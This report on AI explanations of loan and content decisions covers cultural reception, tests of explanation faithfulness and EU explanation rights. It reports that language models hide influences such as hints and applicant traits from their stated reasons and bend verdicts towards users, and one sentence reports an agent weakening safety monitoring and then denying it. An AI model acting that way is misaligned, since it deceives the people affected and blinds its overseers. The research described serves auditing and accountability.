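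Peters and Carman argue that most AI explanations resemble the first kind of answer because they describe what happened inside the system. They counted 183 papers that tested such explanations and only seven that considered explanations citing things like social rules or the system's function. None compared how people reacted to the two kinds. They therefore present the cultural difference in reactions to AI explanations as likely but untested.

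The analogy is inexact in places. A feature attribution describes a model's inner workings, but the features are often facts about a person's circumstances. An attribution that cites debts might seem natural to someone in Seoul who explains a neighbour's behaviour by the neighbour's debts. Some of the alternatives Peters and Carman suggest also differ from the originals mostly in wording. One replaces a program that "knows" what a shape is with a program whose "task" is to classify it.

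The idea is more promising for the bank's refusal of Nadia's loan. An explanation by roles and rules might be that the bank has a duty to protect its depositors, that it therefore lends only below 8% risk, and that it treats regular payments to relatives as a sign of risk. This explanation includes the norms behind the decision, whereas an ordinary one leaves readers to supply them, as Kasirzadeh's example of the job applicant showed. Nadia could then object to a particular norm. Westerners might find that useful too, so the case for such explanations doesn't depend on the cultural theory.

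Countries are also a crude way to group people. Peters and Carman warn that labels such as "individualist" can become stereotypes, and recommend asking participants separately about their nationality, ethnic background, home language and values. *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) shows why this could help. It studied AI agents that act on goals and beliefs. For example, a cooking robot might explain a trip to the shop by its goal of making pancakes, or by its belief that the kitchen had no eggs.

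People who tend to think holistically, paying attention to context and relationships, preferred explanations that cited goals, while those who think more analytically preferred explanations that cited beliefs. Preferences also varied with gender, religion, education and political party, all of which vary within a country, so a bank that chose Nadia's explanation based on her nationality could easily choose wrongly.

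### Trust in different countries

Few experiments have compared users' trust across countries while also varying the explanation. One is *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, by Said, Kang and Potinteu, in which 297 people in Germany and South Korea evaluated a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers varied the topic and one aspect of explainability, which they call contextual information.

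The Korean participants trusted the chatbot more, had a better experience with it and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. People trusted it less on disputed subjects such as migration than on health or entertainment. Country, topic and explanation also had combined effects on people's perceptions, so an explanation that works well for one audience and subject may not work for another. But these effects are hard to estimate precisely with fewer than 300 people.

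These results don't show whether the Koreans trusted the chatbot too much or the Germans too little. That would depend on how good its answers were, and there is no agreed standard for a good answer on a subject like migration. Lower trust might be a sensible response to that lack of a standard, or it might equally be a reaction to an answer the person disliked.

A larger study found that explanations had almost no effect, but the explanations were very weak. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read about algorithms for choices ranging from restaurants to job candidates and medical priority, and rated how likely they were to trust and recommend each one. Some descriptions included a one-sentence explanation. For hiring, it was that the algorithm "uses clustering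 statistical techniques and has shown high predictability when selecting candidates".

Adding such a sentence made no overall difference to trust. This is unsurprising, since the sentence names a technique and describes it as accurate but does not explain any decision, such as why the algorithm rejected an applicant. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues accept that the jargon may have been too difficult for many participants.

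In one study, people who knew more statistics trusted algorithms more than others did for low-stakes decisions, such as music recommendations, but less for important ones. The researchers suggest that these people better understood how a model that is accurate on average can fail in an individual case. The study measured only trust, but if the researchers are right, teaching loan officers some statistics might improve their judgment more than adding a sentence to each explanation.

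Trust was 2% to 5% of the rating scale's length lower in Japan, the United States and Britain than the study's baseline. The country samples were uneven, with more than 300 Americans but only 13 people from Turkey, and the researchers recruited participants through social media. Their statistical model let average trust differ between countries but assumed that an explanation had the same effect in every country. So the study can't show whether explanations raise trust in some countries and lower it in others.

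How a system presents itself may matter as well as what it explains. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) tested chatbots with more and less humanlike designs. The most humanlike version seemed more human to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not significantly so in Egypt, India or Japan. Across the whole sample, the humanlike design didn't make the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent. The experiment didn't test explanations, but it suggests that a bank shouldn't assume all its customers will see a friendly chatbot the same way.

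### Working out the norms together

If people's nationality doesn't predict what an explanation will mean to them, researchers could ask them to help design it. *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (Okolo, 2023) proposes this, based on the idea that people from different cultures can negotiate the norms for dealing with each other. Designers would hold workshops and interviews with users, study what fairness and accountability mean locally, and test explanations in the places where people will use them.

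Okolo points out that in some communities, several people commonly share one device. If Nadia shared a phone with her brother, he could read an explanation that named her transfers and learn how much she sends their parents. A designer who assumed that everyone has a private phone might never think of this problem.

The proposal includes no experiment. Negotiation also raises the question of who speaks for a community. Okolo asks designers to watch for differences of power within communities, including those based on age, caste, gender and religion. For example, the bank might invite respected elders from Nadia's community to discuss family support, but not a cousin who thinks Nadia sends too much money home. The elders might insist that a good daughter always sends money.

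## Whether AI systems state their real reasons

If a language model made the decision and wrote the bank's letter, the letter might not give the real reasons for the decision. The elders, Nadia's cousin and the loan officer would all assume that it did, even if they disagreed about nearly everything in it.

The bank's scoring model produces only a number, so someone has to apply a separate method, such as feature attribution, to find out why that number is 9%. A language model can read Nadia's application, recommend a refusal and write three paragraphs defending it. It generates this text from patterns in human writing, which includes many arguments about fairness, duty and prudence, and it could defend an approval just as fluently. The quality of the argument therefore doesn't show whether anything in it affected the decision.

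Many recent models also write out their working before they answer, in a passage called a chain of thought. This passage can influence the answer because it comes first, but it may still omit something else that influenced the answer.

### A test on Nadia's application

Researchers often test faithfulness by changing one input at a time. For example, an auditor might suspect that the bank's language model is harsher on people who send money abroad than on people who give the same amount to relatives nearby.

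1. The auditor submits Nadia's application 100 times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The model refuses her 60 times.
2. The auditor changes one fact, so that the €300 a month now goes to parents in the same city.
3. The auditor submits the new version 100 times, and the model refuses it 40 times. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large.
4. The auditor reads all 200 explanations and finds that none gives the destination of the money as a reason.

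The destination made a difference of 20 percentage points, so explanations that cite only Nadia's income and credit history are unfaithful, even if they describe both accurately.

The result is harder to interpret when the decision does not change. If a low income and a short credit history were each enough for a refusal, correcting only one would not change the decision, even though both were real reasons.

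Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this kind of test into a score. For each fact in a question, they estimated how much changing it altered the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations presented it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two. Nadia's case might look like this:

| Fact changed | Effect on refusal rate | Explanations that cite it |
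|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 points | 90% |
| Destination of transfers | 20 points | 0% |
| Length of credit history | 10 points | 60% |

The correlation here is only 0.33. It would be 1 if 75% of the explanations cited the destination. Matton and colleagues used the same principle, but they measured effects by how far the whole distribution of answers shifted rather than in percentage points.

In one example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. Turpin and colleagues had documented this pattern in 2023.

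On questions designed to invite stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. Each set had only 30 questions, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the models with confidence. All three models are now old.

### Unfaithful reasons and bad reasons

A model can give a good reason for its answer even when that reason is unfaithful. Another of Matton and colleagues' questions described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. The models almost always answered that nobody could tell. The GPT models explained that the description was ambiguous, which is a good reason for the right answer. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models frequently picked the man who had asked for help with the measurements. The description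 was no clearer, so its ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for the earlier answer. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social status.

A faithful explanation can also give a terrible reason. If the bank wrote that it had refused Nadia because it distrusts people from her parents' country, the letter might accurately state the bank's motive. It would then pass a faithfulness test, but a court might find the refusal unlawful.

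### Hints that models leave out

Another kind of test adds a hint to the question. Nadia's file might contain a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model approves her without the note and refuses her with it, but its letter discusses only her income, the letter is unfaithful.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 academic questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in the hint. Its chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied greatly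 with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden labels on the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The branch manager's note most resembles the professor's opinion, which models left out nearly half the time.

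These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the chains of thought. For the figures above, another language model judged each one. When Young used keywords and a panel of three models instead, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. These rates can therefore help to compare models within one test, but they aren't fixed properties of the models.

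The person who receives the answer may learn even less. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their working but only 28.6% of the time in the answer itself. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases the working mentioned the hint but the answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither did. Young describes the models as suppressing the information, but some of the answers may just have been brief. Either way, Nadia wouldn't see the missing information, because the bank would send her only the letter.

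### A sentence about religion

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences on loan decisions. They had one language model read a few sample applications and suggest facts that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion. Another model then wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that fact. The researchers flagged a fact if it pushed decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

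With up to 2,500 applications and seven models, they found the following.

| Applicants favoured | Models affected | Extra approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| People with good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 points |

Claude Sonnet 4, the model that favoured religious minorities, cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's good credit in the other, though either letter would have looked reasonable by itself.

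These effects are small, and some of the smallest may not be real, because a third of the estimates across all the study's tasks had margins of error that included zero. But an effect of 3.7 points would change about 37 decisions in every 1,000, and most of the people affected couldn't learn from a letter that this had happened.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, and leave others to judge whether the effect is wrong. Most people would object to a lender that considers religion. A preference for formal writing is harder to judge. A lender might see formal writing as a sign of care, while Nadia, who writes in her second language, might see the preference as a penalty for being foreign.

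One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had few hidden influences because it mentioned people's backgrounds so often. In loan decisions, it typically noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The researchers counted this as a mention, but if her background did affect the decision, the statement would mislead her more than silence would.

### Predicting the next decision

The most favourable evidence comes from a different test, which checks whether an explanation helps predict a model's answers to similar cases. If a letter says that Nadia's short credit history was the problem, a reader should expect the model to approve a similar applicant with a longer one. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about real or realistic cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five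 other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer.

The researchers calculated the share of possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% of the time with one, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide.

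Much of that information didn't come from special access to the model's workings. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model for the same answer, the gain for the best GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was even smaller for the other model families. A sensible guess about why someone might refuse Nadia would be nearly as useful as the model's own account. For the strongest models, about 6% to 9% of explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

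The evidence is mixed on whether larger models state their real reasons more reliably. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for counterfactual explanations, which name changes to an input that would change the model's own answer. Each doubling in a model's size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found that size helped only up to a modest level of ability, and Young found no clear relationship. These tests measure different things, so a model could improve on one and not on another.

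### Moral reasons before and after deciding

The explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study were least useful on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, a driverless car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the principle would have required it to go straight on both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the second answer from the first explanation.

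*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasons models give before and after they decide. The study used 640 dilemmas about whom a car should save. The models reasoned before choosing in half of the tests and explained their choice afterward in the other half. Another model classified the reasons as consequentialist if they concerned results, such as saving more lives, or deontological if they concerned duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally.

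When models explained a choice they had already made, about 62% of their reasons were consequentialist, compared with about 53% when they reasoned before choosing. On average, the reasoning before the choice was therefore close to evenly split, although the paper's abstract describes it as mostly deontological.

The difference in reasons doesn't by itself show that the models decide based on duty and then justify their choices by results, because the choices also differed. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. The two sets of reasons were therefore partly about different decisions. Surprisingly, the models talked more about results when they saved fewer people. A fairer comparison would use only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice both ways. Samway and colleagues do have some evidence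 that the earlier reasoning is more faithful, because the reasons models gave before deciding were more closely related to their choices than the reasons they gave afterwards.

Explanations written afterwards can also sound honest without being informative. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, explained their mistakes in guessing a writer's age. They almost never blamed the text or the test. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Sometimes an AI's account of what it did is untrue. ABC News reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

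### Reasons that suit the listener

The bank could ask a language model to explain the same refusal to Nadia, the loan officer and a regulator. The explanations could differ and still all be faithful. A doctor tells a patient and a surgeon different things about the same operation, and all of them can be true. The explanations would be unfaithful if the model told Nadia that it had considered her duty to her parents, and told the officer that it had considered only prudence.

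The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports a 2023 finding by Simmons that models gave moral arguments to match whatever political identity the prompt mentioned.

Language seems to affect models' verdicts more than their reasons. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. The models' moral judgments differed considerably between languages, but their reasoning was much more alike, and utilitarian arguments dominated in five of the six. The values in that reasoning were only weakly and inconsistently related to those of each language's speakers. Nadia might therefore get a different decision if she applied in her parents' language, but the explanation might still reflect little of what her community values.

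Most such experiments change the language of the question and the language of the model's reasoning together. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that they therefore can't show which change caused the difference.

Models also adapt their verdicts to the person asking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 personal conflicts from an internet forum, described each from both sides, and asked four chatbots whether the person telling the story was at fault. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 43% of the conflicts through its ordinary app and in 82.3% through its interface for software developers. Klem and Peters regard clearing both sides as inconsistent, but two people can fall out without either being at fault, and the chatbots had no way to say so. The chatbots also had to answer without giving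 reasons, so the experiment can't show whether their reasons would have changed too.

A stated opinion influences a model more if it is close to the model's own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them an argument for a different rating. If the new rating was one or two points away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the distance towards it. If it was at least four points away, they moved 7% to 24% of the distance. A loan officer who says she is leaning towards refusal might push an undecided model in that direction, then read its reasons as independent support for her view.

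None of these experiments held a decision fixed, varied the listener's country or culture, and then checked the stated reasons against what produced the decision. So far, the evidence that models tailor their verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they disguise their reasons.

### What Nadia could check

Nadia can still check some of the claims in a letter, most easily those about her. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open-weight models choose between short profiles and state what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. If Nadia's letter listed proof of income as missing, she could look for the payslip in her file.

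A model's complaint about a candidate may be true without being its real reason for rejecting that candidate. Rastogi tested this by adding a sentence that supplied the missing fact. Three of the models switched to the rejected candidate more often after this sentence than after an irrelevant one. But there was no reliable difference with three other models, or with the original three when they chose among six candidates instead of four.

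A user can check more when written rules determine the decision and a language model only explains it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this arrangement with 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In one case, American rules barred a family from public housing for two separate reasons: they had more than $100,000 in assets, and they owned a suitable home. One model's explanation was true and cited the correct regulation, but it mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would still be refused because of the home.

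Such explanations are common. Of the explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, 37% named nothing that the applicant could change to reverse the decision. The best commercial models did much better. They named enough for the applicant to reverse the decision in at least 92% of refusals with several reasons, though their average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped most of the weaker models considerably. Anyone with the rules and the file can find an omission like this by checking whether correcting the stated problem would reverse the refusal.

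If the language model itself made the decision, there are no such rules to consult. Nadia could confirm that her credit history is short and that the bank's policy allows staff to consider it, but not that it changed the decision. The what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend would help only if she could use it many times. Suppose the model refuses her 60% of the time with transfers abroad and 40% with transfers in the same city, as in the auditor's test. If she tried each version once, there would be a 48% chance that she got the same decision for both, and a 16% chance that the model refused only the version with local transfers.

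## Credit refusals and content removals in practice

EU law entitles Nadia to some information about the decision, even if the bank leaves it out of its letter. The most relevant provisions are two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

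Article 15 lets people see the data that an organisation holds about them. An organisation that makes automated decisions of this kind must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no rights by itself. Scholars therefore argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

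The word "solely" caused a second dispute, because a bank can say that its loan officer made the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how the EU's highest court limited this defence in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Nadia's bank refuses everyone above 8%, so Article 22 would probably still apply if an officer merely passed on the refusal. It might not apply if an officer reconsidered every application and often overruled the model. In that case Nadia would get more human judgment but lose her right to information under this part of the GDPR.

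### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the first dispute. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had calculated automatically that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the company to explain its logic. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company still told her nothing more. Vienna's city council,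 which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had met its obligation, so CK went to court again.

By then there were clear signs that the company's account was false. According to the information it had sent CK, her credit standing was very good, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her a bad risk even for €10 a month. CK had reason to be suspicious because a good score didn't fit with a refusal. If the company had sent her an equally false account of a bad score, she might never have doubted it.

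The Viennese court asked an expert what CK would need in order to check the company's account. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have checked whether the formula produced the results the company said it did.

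### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The judges reached this result partly by comparing translations of the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The word used means "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "important" in the Spanish and Polish. The judges decided that the information should be all three.

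They also ruled that a company can't satisfy the duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. They suggested that telling CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Nadia's bank could therefore largely meet the standard by telling her that it would have approved the loan if she had sent €100 a month instead of €300.

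The judgment makes an explanation easier to read but does little to help the applicant verify it. The expert had wanted CK to have the formula so that she could test Dun & Bradstreet's account. The judges required the company to describe what it "actually" did, which forbids an invented account, but an applicant can't tell from a short, clear description whether it is true. However, they said the company must explain the difference between the score it sent CK and the one behind the refusal.

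The ruling on trade secrets partly fills this gap. A company that considers the information secret, or thinks it would expose other people's data, must hand it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. So a court could check whether the company's explanation matches the formula, even if CK never sees the formula.

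That protection is slow. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). CK's case therefore went back to Vienna more than five years after a judge first held that the company owed her more information, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### What Nadia would learn

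An explanation that meets this standard would help Nadia most in checking whether the bank followed its own rules. An honest description of how the bank used her data would reveal that it had counted her transfers. To show that this broke the bank's policy, she would still need to know the policy, but the judgment concerns the use of her data, not the bank's lending manual.

The explanation would help less with accuracy. Under another part of Article 15, Nadia can check her data for errors, such as her brother's €200. But an explanation that smaller transfers would have lowered the estimate doesn't establish whether 9% was right, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed.

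The explanation would help her argue about whether the policy was right. The judges said that access should let people check that an organisation is processing their data lawfully, so she could use the explanation to raise a legal objection, such as that the policy discriminates by national origin. She could also tell the bank what the transfers mean in her community. Article 22 obliges the bank to let her express that view, but not to agree with it.

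### Two newer laws

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 fits Nadia's case better than the GDPR. It applies whenever assessing someone's creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, so the bank can't avoid it by having an officer sign the letter. The directive requires member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

Under Article 18(8), Nadia can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. It has to cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the bank to review the refusal.

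The directive also sets a standard for judging the answer. Article 18(3) requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the loan. Nadia could argue that the country her money goes to isn't a financial circumstance. The bank would have a stronger case for counting the amount, since €300 a month is an expense in the ordinary sense. Even with this shared legal test, the two sides could still disagree about what is proportionate.

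Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right belongs to the decision-subject, whereas Article 14 concerns the officer who oversees the system.

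However, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. That may go slightly too far, since "only to the extent" seems to let Article 86 cover anything the directive omits, such as an account of how the officer combined their own judgment with the model's estimate.

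The starting date of Article 86 is also not entirely clear. The July 2026 amendment that postponed Article 14, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), was partly a response to delayed technical standards for high-risk systems. The amended list of dates, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and doesn't include Article 86 among the exceptions. On a plain reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since that date.

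But the exceptions do include the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules also start only on 2 December 2027 for uses such as access to essential services. A bank could argue that until then none of its systems count as high-risk, so it has nothing to explain under Article 86. Nadia could reply that the article refers to systems listed in an annex, and that the annex already exists. The wording partly supports both readings.

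| Law | When it applies to a loan | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The decision is solely automated, or the lender draws strongly on a score | Her data, the procedure and principles actually applied, human intervention, a chance to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The assessment involves automated processing | An explanation of its logic, risks, significance and effects, and a review |
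| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender relies on a high-risk system and no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Reasons a lawyer would recognise

All three laws leave open what a good explanation contains. "Logic" could mean anything from a sentence saying that the bank used AI to a full set of equations. Górski reports that before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an appeals court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights that a system gives to each factor across all cases. Such weights can mislead people about their own cases. A model might give income half the weight overall, even though one applicant was refused mainly because of her credit history.

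Górski argues that credit applicants need a legal justification more than a technical explanation. Tools such as LIME and SHAP mainly help technical staff understand and improve models. Górski and colleagues showed lawyers passages of text that an AI system had highlighted as important to its decision. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and found this kind of explanation alien. A bank that sends such output to a customer may formally comply with the law without telling her anything she can act on, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

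Like Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, Górski uses judges as an example. People expect judges to state the facts, cite the law and explain how the law applies to those facts, not to report their own mood. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't be able to justify its decision just by citing the score.

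For Nadia, such a justification might include her income and expenses, the bank's 8% limit, the directive's test of relevance, and an argument that payments of €300 a month are relevant to a loan of €10,000. She could then dispute a particular step, for example by saying that she can stop the transfers whenever she likes, so they don't reduce what she can repay the way rent does.

This improves on the general case for justification that Babic, Cohen and Savulescu made, because it specifies the law and the contract as the standard. It doesn't remove the disagreement over family duty, since a lawful refusal can still offend Nadia's community. But she would learn which rules the bank claims to have followed.

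As with any justification, the reasons in such a letter might not be the real ones, and courts may allow this. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a case about COMPAS in Górski's sources, judges accepted the algorithm's secrecy because the decision had a separate rationale. If Nadia's nationality had raised her estimate, a letter about her expenses could meet every legal requirement and still hide the discrimination.

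Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate, but acknowledges that the models may state falsehoods convincingly. Such models often leave out what influenced them, so a bank that followed this advice would still need to establish what its scoring model had done. The phrase "actually applied" in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports this conclusion. Nadia needs to know the real reasons for the decision so that she can tell what to object to, and she needs the legal reasons to judge whether her objection should succeed.

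### What legal experts made of the tools

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in AI and data-protection law what they thought of standard explanation methods. The researchers approached about thirty specialists, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts read about a bank that used a model to refuse loans, and answered the questionnaire as if they were the bank's legal consultants. All saw a chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall. Each also saw two of three explanations of a single refusal: a feature attribution, a table of counterfactual examples, or a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for an approval.

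The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The overall chart did worst because it included nothing about the customer. Opinions on the other explanations varied.

| Explanation | Could a customer use it to contest the refusal? | Could she use it to check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chart | No | No |
| Feature attribution | Experts split evenly | Mostly no |
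| Counterfactual examples | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| Rules | Experts doubtful or opposed | Opinions varied |

The counterfactual examples come closest to what the Court of Justice suggested a few weeks later. The experts' answers imply that they may help a customer dispute a decision with the bank without showing her whether she is right. One expert thought such an example would "make a customer happy", because it told her how to improve her chances, but couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Another said that customers can contest a decision even if they don't understand the explanation.

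Most of the experts wanted the same information whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. This makes sense, since a customer who asks for an explanation usually doesn't know whether the model was right.

In the interviews, two experts argued strongly for adding a justification. One said these explanations mostly lack the arguments a person would want to make. Others asked for plain text alongside the charts, or for a short explanation that customers could expand step by step. These requests support Górski's view, but they come from people whose profession is legal argument. Ordinary borrowers might care more about how to get the loan.

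Nine people can't represent the legal profession, and only four of them saw the rules. They judged the raw output of research software, which one of them called a good intermediate stage before a final product. A bank could improve that output by rewriting it. The study also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful, but CK's experience shows that they may not be.

### When a platform removes a post

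Lenders explain their decisions to people in one country, under one body of credit law, while large online platforms have to explain theirs to people almost everywhere. The platforms usually do this under a single set of rules, even though surveys find that societies differ in how strict their norms are.

Suppose Nadia, annoyed with the bank, posts on a social network in her parents' language. She ends the post with a saying that literally means "may your roof fall on you". In her community, people say this to friends who turn up late. An automated filter treats the saying as a threat and removes the post.

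The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles her to an explanation. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or demotes a post, stops payments for it or suspends an account must send the user a "statement of reasons". For Nadia, it would have to include:

- what the platform did, and where and for how long the restriction applies
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on a complaint or on its own initiative
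- whether it used automated means to find the post or to make the decision
- the law or the term of its contract that it thinks she broke, and why
- how she can challenge the decision.

The statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so that she can effectively challenge the decision. She can complain to the platform, which must not decide her complaint by automated means alone. She can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform, or go to court.

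This goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because the platform has to name the rule and say why the post breaks it. The statement therefore contains the beginnings of a justification. Nadia is in a much better position to judge it than she was with the loan, because she has the main evidence, her own post, and knows what the saying means. If the platform claims that she threatened violence, she can see at once that it has misunderstood her, though the person who reviews her complaint may find that much harder to see.

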